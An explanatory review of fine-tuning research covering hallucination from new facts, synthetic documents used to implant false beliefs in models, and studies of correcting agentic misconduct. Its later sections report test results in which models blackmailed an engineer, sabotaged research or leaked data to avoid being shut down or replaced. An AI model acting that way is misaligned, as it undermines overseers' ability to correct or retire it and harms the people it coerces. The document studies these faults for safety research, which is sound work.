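Mistakes also increased on kinds of questions that the training set didn't include. For instance, learning unfamiliar locations could lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as the model learning a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge. The study used only one model and went through the data 50 times, which few developers do. But *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists two other controlled studies that found more hallucination after fine-tuning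 on unknown facts, one with long answers and one with instruction data.

Later work reproduced the result but casts doubt on the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models and found a similar drop, of about 15 percentage points on facts the model had known. They then taught a model invented facts about places, some with names that sounded like real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If fine-tuning taught a general habit of answering without knowledge, it should do similar damage in both cases. With city-like names, the model forgot more real facts as the number of new ones grew, but with random codes it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This suggests that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar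 names, and it counts against the idea that the network runs out of room.

The experiment doesn't fully rule out the hypothesis. A model might learn to guess only when a question contains a strange code. More importantly, Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model had known, while the hypothesis is mainly about questions the model can't answer. A model could start guessing at those without forgetting anything. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a consistent finding, that models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way that unfamiliar examples were answered in the training data.

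In another of the 2024 experiments, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. It had evidently learned to say "I don't know" to new questions as well. It had also become too cautious, because its correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all the questions.

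### When more examples make answers worse

Even a single pass through a modest number of unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, tested five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the same kind of short factual question. They sorted the training facts into five levels by how often the base model completed them correctly, and fine-tuned on between 60 examples and the full set. Llama 3 8B did best with 240 examples. The paper's main result is that models trained on 1,920 examples were up to 14 percentage points less accurate than models trained on 240.

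That figure overstates the effect of quantity because it compares 1,920 facts that the model never got right with 240 that it got right between a quarter and half of the time. When both sets contained only unknown facts, the drop was 8.9 points. After one pass through the 1,920 unknown facts, the model could state only about 17% of them.

Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to drift from the base model. On questions that the base model answered well, they compared the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens before and after SFT. The difference shrank as the number of training examples rose from 60 to 240, then grew again, most of all with unfamiliar facts. Accuracy fell as the difference grew. This correlation is weak evidence that drift caused the decline, because when the base model already has the right answer, a large change in its predictions will usually favour a wrong one.

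Their next experiment is more informative because it changes the weights directly. They ranked the weights of each fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model by how much each had changed relative to its original size, then restored the most changed ones to their original values. The table gives accuracy on new questions of the same types as the training questions.

| Training examples | Weights restored | Unknown facts | Partly known facts | Well-known facts |
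|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | None | 55.3% | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| 1,920 | None | 45.0% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| 1,920 | 20% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 58.7% |
| 1,920 | 40% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| 1,920 | 60% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Restoring 20% of the weights brought the model trained on unknown facts almost back to its performance with 240 examples. It could still state 15% of the new facts, so the procedure mostly undid damage. Restoring 60% left the model unable to answer at all. The table also shows that extra examples seriously harmed the model only when the facts were unknown. With well-known facts, the model did slightly better after training on 1,920 examples than on 240.

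Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the weight updates contribute nothing to knowledge. They base this on the 20% of weights that changed most, which account for over 90% of the total relative change. But relative change is large for any weight that started near zero, even if it barely moved, so the network may have changed much less than this suggests.

### Facts taught through documents

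In all of these experiments on question answering, each new fact appeared as a single question with a short answer. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) instead trains the model on a large amount of machine-written text that contains the fact and resembles pretraining data, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, each starting with a marker, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

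The team ran three kinds of test to find out how deeply the model believed a fact, meaning how far it treated the fact like one it had learned in pretraining. One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

- **Use in other tasks.** The model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, where the false temperature would affect the result.
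- **Resistance to challenge.** The team told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text containing the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** The team trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the implanted claims.

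SDF did well on all three for most facts. Stating the false fact in a carefully written prompt worked about as well for the practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Directly editing the weights linked to the fact did poorly on all three. In a separate test, giving a reasoning model more time to think made little difference to facts taught by SDF.

The results were weaker when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts, could also tell most of the false facts from true ones. It failed on the most plausible false facts, including all those about events after the model's pretraining data ended. Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may be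 detecting traces of the synthetic text instead of disbelief.

Variety in the documents mattered most when the model had to apply a fact. The team kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well as it did after training on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Quantity mattered too, since the model usually came to believe a fact only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. *SPA* (2026) reports a similar effect for facts from Wikipedia passages, where five rewritten versions of each passage were too few and 27 gave better results.

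### The same content as documents and as chat

SDF differs from the question-answering experiments in many ways, so its success doesn't show whether documents are a better format than chat. Anthropic tested this more directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). To teach models the contents of Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should think and behave, the researchers produced several sets of documents about it. They then turned each set into chat data by having Claude write a user question for every document, with a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer, and trained separate models on the two formats.

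For every set of documents, models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination than models trained on the chat version. On open-ended questions, training on documents was only slightly better. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because open-ended questions depend more on behaviour, which chat examples are good at teaching. The documents also affected how the models behaved in ethical dilemmas, which is a separate question from whether they learned the facts.

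Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents produce better recall than chat data, but their proposed explanation resembles the earlier hypothesis about assertion. In pretraining, a model learns a lot of true information from documents, whereas chat data mostly teaches it how to use what it knows. Chat examples about an unfamiliar subject could therefore teach it either that the information is true or that the assistant tends to make things up on that subject.

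Anthropic presents its result as agreeing with Slocum and colleagues, but they found that synthetic chats about their false facts worked less well than documents only when they masked the user's messages, as SFT normally does. When they included those messages in the loss, the chats worked as well as documents. If Anthropic masked the user's questions, the masking may explain some of the advantage it found for documents. *FineInstructions* (2026) also reports that a model absorbs knowledge more efficiently when developers rewrite pretraining documents as instructions and answers. Chat formatting alone therefore probably doesn't make a fact hard to learn.

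### Format and amount, not the loss

SFT and SDF use the same loss for each token, so when training on short answers fails to teach facts, the failure can't be a general limitation of that loss. They differ in which tokens the loss includes, how many there are, and what text comes before them. Fifty passes over a five-token answer train the model on 250 tokens about the fact, while Slocum and colleagues trained on about 20 million tokens for each fact.

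The wording of the examples determines which probabilities the loss changes. The demonstration about Benedict raises

p("Hubbard County" | "Where is Benedict located?")

Training on a repeated question about Benedict doesn't directly raise p("Benedict" | "a town in Hubbard County is"), and *The Future of Facts* cites a finding that fine-tuning on "A is B" doesn't teach a model that "B is A". A varied set of documents states the fact in both directions and draws consequences from it, so training directly affects many such probabilities. The varied contexts also keep the loss from falling to zero as soon as the model can repeat one sentence. These differences may explain why a model can use a fact it learned from varied documents but often can only state one it learned from repeated questions.

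A model can also learn new facts from short answers without losing much of its other knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model on known facts for one pass, to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained the model on new facts with the ordinary loss plus a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions, a method known as self-distillation. The model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT, but its accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 2 points instead of 15. The method also helped when they trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where new facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on a separate set of facts was 82.0% before training, 79.5% after ordinary SFT and 85.2% after self-distillation.

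## Why fine-tuning is a separate stage, and how one behaviour is corrected

Because pretraining and SFT use the same loss for each token, a developer could mix the demonstrations into the pretraining text and train only once. Some developers do add instruction data before SFT, as in Olmo 3's midtraining, but they still run SFT as a separate stage afterwards. They usually give five reasons, some much stronger than others: good demonstrations are scarce, an SFT run takes little compute, one base model can serve several purposes, a fault can be fixed without repeating pretraining, and later training has the most influence on default behaviour.

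### Scarce demonstrations

When Ouyang and colleagues began work on InstructGPT, they had to create even the prompts, because people seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. Contractors made up arbitrary tasks and based others on the uses customers had described when applying to OpenAI's waiting list. The final set had about 13,000 demonstrations, far fewer than the documents in a pretraining run.

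*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for information and write reports, describes collecting expert demonstrations by hand as labour-intensive, costly and hard to scale. Demonstrations are less scarce now that models write many of them, but even with model-written responses, the SFT set for Olmo 3 Think 32B has only about 22 billion tokens, about 1/250 of the pretraining text.

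Machine-written data can also take a lot of resources to produce. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) estimate that generating it for Olmo 3's post-training emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 472 tonnes for the final pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter model.

The scarcity of demonstrations is a reason to use each one carefully, but it doesn't require a separate stage, because a developer could instead repeat them many times within the pretraining mixture.

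### The cost of a run

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × N × T

Here N is the number of parameters in use and T is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. N is the same in pretraining and SFT, so the compute each stage uses is roughly proportional to its tokens. Two passes through 22 billion tokens make 44 billion, or 0.8% of Olmo 3 32B's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens.

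Morrison and colleagues' published records agree closely with this estimate. The table gives GPU-hours (the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran) for the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter models.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 100% |
| SFT on reasoning examples, one run | 9,015 | 0.9% |
| SFT for the Instruct model | 647 | 0.06% |
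| Preference training for the Think model | 661 | 0.06% |
| RL for the Think model | 95,900 | 9.1% |

SFT already took relatively little compute in 2022. Training the largest InstructGPT model with SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). The final RL model took 60, and Ouyang and colleagues put the pretraining of GPT-3 at 3,640. SFT used about 0.13% as much compute as pretraining. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on another open model, all of post-training took about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours. At the report's price of €2 per GPU-hour, that is about €8,000 out of €500,000.

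A single SFT run takes little compute, so developers do many of them as they experiment. Morrison and colleagues counted 299,635 GPU-hours of SFT for the whole Olmo 3 family, including trial runs and failures. Runs that didn't produce a released model took 93% of those hours. The SFT total was about 7% of the corresponding total for pretraining.

Keeping SFT separate also makes faults easier to fix. If a model behaves badly after SFT, its developer can go back to the saved base model, change some of the demonstrations and train again. Comparing two versions that differ only in their SFT data then shows what the change did. If the demonstrations were part of the pretraining mixture, fully testing each change would require another pretraining run. The advantage is smaller for RL, which now takes a substantial share of the computation for reasoning models.

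### Several models from one base

The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 32B share 1,120,912 GPU-hours of training, including the SFT on reasoning examples. Producing the Instruct model took another 7,128 GPU-hours, or 0.6% as much. Pretraining a separate network for it would have nearly doubled the total GPU-hours.

A developer could instead train one network to give both long reasoning and brief answers, with a marker in the prompt to select the style. But a separate stage also lets people make versions that nobody planned during pretraining. For example, a hospital or a small company can adapt a published base model even though it could not afford to pretrain one.

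The two models share both a base model and the reasoning SFT. According to Morrison and colleagues, they share the reasoning SFT because it improved the Instruct model's maths and coding without making its answers longer.

### How far later training sets the default

Developers run SFT after pretraining partly so that further training on web pages doesn't reverse its changes to the weights. A fairly small amount of training at the end can greatly change how a model responds by default. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French, although its training data was almost entirely in English. The SFT and RL that made this difference took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

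Order may not be the only cause. Demonstrations also have a chat template around them, so a network trained on a mixture of demonstrations and documents could learn to answer questions inside the template and continue documents outside it. Mixing might then produce a similar default. Putting the demonstrations last is probably more dependable, and the developer doesn't have to find the right proportion for a mixture that will take weeks to train on.

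Later training also changes a model's behaviour more in some situations than in others. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 accepted the premise, and InstructGPT offered several theories about the benefits. They suspect this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. When a prompt differs enough from the demonstrations, patterns learned in pretraining may still determine the answer.

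### Why SFT comes before reinforcement learning

Because RL can reinforce only responses that the model produces itself, it learns slowly when good ones are rare. Suppose a problem has one correct response, which the model gives with probability p, and RL gives it a reward of 1. SFT on that response increases log p, while RL increases the average reward, which is p itself. The two gradients are related by

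gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

On average, RL therefore pushes the model towards the correct response p times as strongly as SFT does. Its push is half as strong when p is one half, and a millionth as strong when p is one in a million.

RL often gets no training signal from a hard problem because every attempt fails. If the model makes eight attempts and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.8%. If SFT first raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes about 34%. Some RL methods make larger updates when successes are rare, but this doesn't help when there are none.

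Researchers have run into this problem with tasks that need an unusual output format. *Cell-o1* (2025) describes training a model to label biological cells. When the team applied RL directly to a pretrained model, it made so many formatting and labelling mistakes that its rewards were zero or negative, and learning stalled. SFT on worked examples made valid answers common enough for RL to reward. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model had to build a database and look up facts in it. RL from the base model failed even with a special prompt and rewards for the right format, because the model went back to answering from memory. A short period of SFT fixed this. Models taken from early in the SFT run started RL with lower scores but ended up about as good as those with more SFT.

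A model's own responses can be enough training data for this stage. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the base model mixed languages and produced irrelevant text early in RL. The researchers had it answer problems and kept only responses that were correct, entirely in English and properly finished. The whole SFT stage was two passes over 2,000 of these responses.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* takes this further by removing almost everything except the format. For one version of its 1-billion-parameter model, SFT consisted of eight three-line examples with wrong arithmetic, such as 655 + 115 = 26. The examples taught the model only to mark off its reasoning and put the final answer in a fixed place. RL on GSM8K followed, and the table shows how often at least one of two attempts was correct afterwards.

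| Training before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| SFT on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| SFT on eight examples with correct sums | 60.93% |
| SFT on eight examples with wrong sums | 69.30% |

Much of the gap between the first row and the others may be due to formatting. The scoring program accepted only answers in the required layout, and the model trained with RL alone formatted its solutions poorly. Given 32 attempts at each problem, that model solved 80.1% of them, and the versions with SFT were less than 10 points ahead. RL without SFT therefore produced a model that could solve most of the problems, but not reliably.

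It is harder to explain why eight wrong sums led to a better result than thousands of correct solutions. The researchers suggest that long training on one style of solution limits what the model tries during RL. Chance may also have contributed, since there is no obvious reason for wrong sums to work 8 points better than correct ones. But nearly all the other small sets of format examples also beat the full solutions. The study used one small model and one simple benchmark, so it doesn't show that larger models or harder problems need only the format.

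SFT before RL doesn't always improve the final result. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) found that a search agent reached about the same accuracy with or without it. However, training sometimes collapsed and the model began to write garbled commands, which happened only without SFT. Together, these studies suggest that SFT often helps RL by making usable output frequent and training stable. They don't test whether SFT matters more when the demonstrations contain a skill that the base model lacks, as it could.

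### A fault in agent scenarios

In May 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of how it corrected one behaviour in its Claude models. The fault had appeared in fictional tests, where models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In these tests, a model acts as an agent, using tools such as email to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. In one scenario, an agent with the goal of serving American interests learns that it will be wiped and finds emails showing that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair.

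Kutasov and colleagues studied the fault mainly in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main measure was the share of runs in which the model took the harmful action, averaged over three tests that gave it an opportunity to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 22%.

They considered three possible causes:

- Anthropic's training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct.
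- The model might have generalised badly from other training, such as training for capabilities.
- The safety training might have left out situations of this kind, so that the model followed patterns from pretraining instead.

They concluded that the third cause was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of its safety data was ordinary chats without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but an agent with access to a company's email is in a very different situation. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI might in science fiction.

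Some evidence for this comes from the research sabotage test, where the model did much more harm when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have linked good conduct partly to the Claude character, so it was less effective under a different name. But the harm was still fairly common with the name Claude, so this link can't be the whole explanation.

Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions, which the safety training had lacked, also helped. In one RL experiment, the researchers added both to ordinary chats containing harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the agent tests than a model trained on the plain chats. Better SFT data lowered the rate of harm, as did training on documents about good conduct before SFT.

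These results fit a gap in coverage, but they don't prove that a gap caused the fault, because good examples might also counteract a bad habit that other training had created. Kutasov and colleagues note that harmful behaviour kept falling during RL, even in a model without the new data, and take this as evidence against the other two causes. But those RL runs used only tasks that target harmlessness. They can't show the effect of Claude 4's training on coding and other capabilities, so they are weak evidence against the second cause.

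### From refusals to reasons

The obvious remedy was to train on situations like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers collected responses and had another model remove those in which the assistant did something harmful. The remaining transcripts all showed the right decision in a situation very similar to the tests, but SFT on about 10,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%.

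Next, the researchers added an instruction when generating the transcripts and deleted it before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. Training on this data reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

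The published excerpts show how the responses changed. In one scenario, without the extra instruction, an AI that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system, but spends much of its answer on its own goals and the rival's poor safety record. In another, with the instruction, an AI considers changing performance data. It reasons that this would falsify records and that it opposes deception, then looks for a legitimate way to raise its complaint.

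The second kind of response may affect more situations because SFT changes weights that the model also uses in other situations. If an answer is mostly about ship propellers, much of its loss comes from words with little relevance to blackmail. An explanation of why an agent shouldn't falsify records contains ideas that also apply to framing a colleague or sabotaging research. This would also explain why responses with the right action could have so little effect. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation in the visible answer, since they turned off the model's separate thinking text for these datasets.

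They also report that leaving one instruction in the training data lowered the rate of harm further. The instruction told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, but the target response was still highly ethical. A likely reason is that the instruction makes the ethical response less probable at first, so the loss pushes the model harder towards it.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the temptation rather than an AI agent. Each user has a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. In the published example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests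 examining an earlier automated failure, speeding up the approval process, and allowing immediate automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

The table compares this dataset with the near-copies of the tests.

| SFT data | Tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Near-copies, keeping only harmless conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasoning about values | 29 million | about 3% |
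| Near-copies, with reasoning about values | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | not given | 19% |

The advice data did as well as the largest set of near-copies, though it had only about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. Its 3 million tokens amount to less than a millionth of the text Olmo 3 was pretrained on. Training on so little data is quick enough that a team can compare many versions of a dataset.

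To write each example, Claude produced a scenario from principles in its constitution, then drafted a prompt and revised it to sound more like a real person. It answered the prompt with a relevant part of the constitution in its instructions. A new instance of Claude then compared the answer with that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit better. Skipping this rewrite raised the rate of harm to 19%, almost as high as with no training, while skipping the prompt revision raised it to only 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

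Training on dilemmas with generally sensible answers was therefore not enough. Even the unrevised answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, yet training on them had little effect. For the near-copies, an instruction alone had brought the rate down to 3%, but that training used about ten times as much data. The comparison doesn't show which changes in the rewritten answers mattered. The rewritten answers may have given better reasons or applied the same principles more consistently.

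The advice data was also less independent of the tests than its subject matter suggests, because the researchers had aimed it at the same problem. When Claude generated the principles behind the scenarios, its instructions included a summary of that problem, which was that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests.

### Why near-copies of a test can hide a fault

A test of harmful conduct is useful because its result gives some idea of what a model might do in situations nobody has tested. Training on near-copies weakens that connection. Suppose scenarios like the test make up 1% of the difficult situations an agent will meet, and the model does harm in 22% of all of them. If training lowers the rate to 1% in those scenarios and changes nothing elsewhere, the overall rate is

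0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 22% ≈ 21.8%

The test would show that the problem had almost disappeared, although the model had hardly changed. The model's developer would also have lost a way to detect the problem.

Anthropic's experiments had a similar result. Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader, held-out automated assessment that looks for misconduct in many other situations. Training on situations like the tests lowered the measured rate of blackmail and other harm, but did not reduce misalignment on the held-out assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests.

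Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on them. These models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence that the choice of data mattered.

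Training directly on a test situation can still make sense when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a particular jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. If the developer only needs to block that prompt, examples of it are the right training data. Blackmail in a fictional office was a sign of a much wider problem, so they needed a test that the training data had not copied. Even a held-out test becomes less independent if a team repeatedly chooses its training data based on the results.

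All of this evidence comes from a developer testing its own models, with its own constitution and largely its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies may get different results, and that a score of zero doesn't rule out harm in situations the tests miss. They call their methods only part of the solution and no replacement for good RL training. For example, they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its scoring if later RL rewards this.

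## Whether values should be taught before fine-tuning

Training a model on near-copies of a test can change its behavior in that test and hardly anywhere else. This is an example of a broader objection to leaving behavior to the last stages of training. Demonstrations show what to do in a limited number of situations, and several different motives could produce the same responses. Some researchers therefore want to teach a model its values earlier, through documents that explain them, so that when SFT starts, the model is already inclined to interpret the demonstrations as intended.

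### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose a company's demonstrations show an assistant declining to send customers' data to an outside firm. The assistant might be protecting the customers, obeying the company or avoiding anything that looks risky. These motives would lead to different behaviour if the company itself ordered a harmful use of the data, but no demonstration covers that case. The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities of the target responses, so it can be equally low for a model with any of the three motives.

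A rough way to express this is to treat SFT as weighing two motives, A and B, against the evidence:

log odds of A over B after SFT ≈ log odds before SFT + Σᵢ log [p(response i | A) / p(response i | B)]

A demonstration that fits both motives equally well adds log 1, which is zero, so the balance between A and B stays where earlier training left it, however often the demonstration is repeated. But if the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of A, a single response that is ten times as likely under B makes them about even. Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation, and a network may not have anything as well defined as a motive, but the formula helps explain why experiments on early training have had such different results.

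In other situations the demonstrations give no guidance. Kutasov and colleagues think a model then falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect, which is how they explained the blackmail. Pretraining text includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) discusses the possibility that agents trained on such text will behave the same way, a possibility known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment here means behavior, especially harmful behavior, that conflicts with what the developers intended.

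### Two values from the same examples

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how training on documents can settle a question that demonstrations leave open. A model specification, such as Claude's constitution, is a developer's description of how its models should behave. After pretraining and before SFT, the researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to teach models the contents of a specification and the reasons behind it.

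The demonstrations expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or just because of the taste. The team wrote one specification that based the preferences on affordability and another that based them on attachment to American culture. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents about one specification, then gave both copies the same SFT on the cheese examples.

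The two models also differed on subjects that the cheese examples didn't cover. The first preferred more affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. For comparison, the team also trained models on the documents and general instruction data but not the cheese examples. These models showed the intended value less strongly. The documents seem to have supplied the value, and the cheese examples seem to have led each model to treat it as its own.

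These conditions favour the documents because neither value conflicts with any demonstration. The experiment also measures only stated preferences, and a question about transport gives the model no incentive to abandon them.

### Harmful conduct by agents

Li and colleagues then used a test much like the one in which Claude committed blackmail. In the test, a company may replace its email agent, and the agent can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The specification for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The SFT data consisted of single chat exchanges without tools.

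| Training | Harmful conduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful conduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor this SFT | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations in the second row included the assistant's reasoning as well as its answer, as in the SFT stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment method. On both models, training on documents followed by SFT without written reasoning also worked better than SFT with written reasoning.

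More SFT narrowed the gap. The team kept the documents at 41 million tokens and increased the number of SFT examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents improved results at every SFT dataset size, and with them Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as much SFT data for a similar result. On Qwen3-32B, however, heavy SFT with written reasoning did about as well as documents followed by SFT. Both rates were close to zero by then, so a harder test might still separate the two methods. These results come from one training run per setting.

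The experiment changes the content of training as well as the order, because the documents add 41 million tokens about self-preservation, the subject of the test. Training another model on the same documents after SFT would show how much of the benefit depends on the order.

The team also compared three specifications built around the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed sub-rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful conduct. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time when trained on the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules added and 2% with the reasons added.

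Anthropic has used a similar approach on Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories in which an AI acts in accordance with it, then on a small, generic set of chats. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This rate covers blackmail alone, unlike the 22% average for Claude Sonnet 4. Many of the stories showed how the character dealt with self-criticism or set boundaries in ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents reduced harmful conduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the psychological content was necessary or any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

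To test whether the gains would survive RL, the researchers prepared four versions of one of Anthropic's smaller models. One received only generic SFT. The other three first trained on constitutional documents, then received either the same generic SFT, SFT on harmlessness, or SFT on questions about the model's values. All four then underwent RL on harmlessness tasks. The benefit of the documents persisted, and RL improved the models further. But this RL rewarded the kind of conduct the documents described, so RL on coding or other tasks where a harmful shortcut can earn a reward would be a harder test.

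Training on the documents also didn't fully connect the values to how the model described itself. The model gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what "you" think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### How early to start

Values taught during pretraining would be expensive to revise, so it matters how early the material that teaches them has to appear. Two studies from January 2026 examined this by pretraining small models.

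In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was harmful but would help an AI pursue its own goals. On the main set of questions, a model trained without the synthetic documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them.

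The team had generated those documents from the test questions, an average of about 2,800 per question, so some of this improvement probably comes from training on near-copies. On a second set of questions, which came from textbooks and had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. This is better evidence that the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the documents.

Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the main questions and leaving it at 40% on the textbook questions. After identical SFT and preference training, the model trained on these documents chose the harmful action less often than the model without extra documents. This counts against a simple version of the self-fulfilling hypothesis, in which a model copies whatever AI behavior its training text describes. Text about misconduct may also make misconduct easier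 to address in later training.

The benefit of the good documents lasted through SFT and preference training. When the prompt told the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. But the safety examples in SFT mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test covered AI systems that deceive people or seek power. SFT aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed more of the gap.

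Adding the documents late worked almost as well as including them throughout. A model that received them only in about the last 1% of its training before SFT chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the model that had them throughout. The late-trained model used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. If this holds for larger models, a developer could add such documents to an existing base model without repeating pretraining. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in the average score on seven capability benchmarks.

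In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some versions, a special tag also marked harmful text. The team then measured how often the models produced harmful content.

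The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. After a further round of SFT on school maths, starting at around 20% worked best. The team also tested SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations and drops those after which the model assigns a high probability to the harmful-text tag. SafeBeam generally worked best when the tagged data was included from the beginning, probably because the model had more practice connecting the tag with harmful text.

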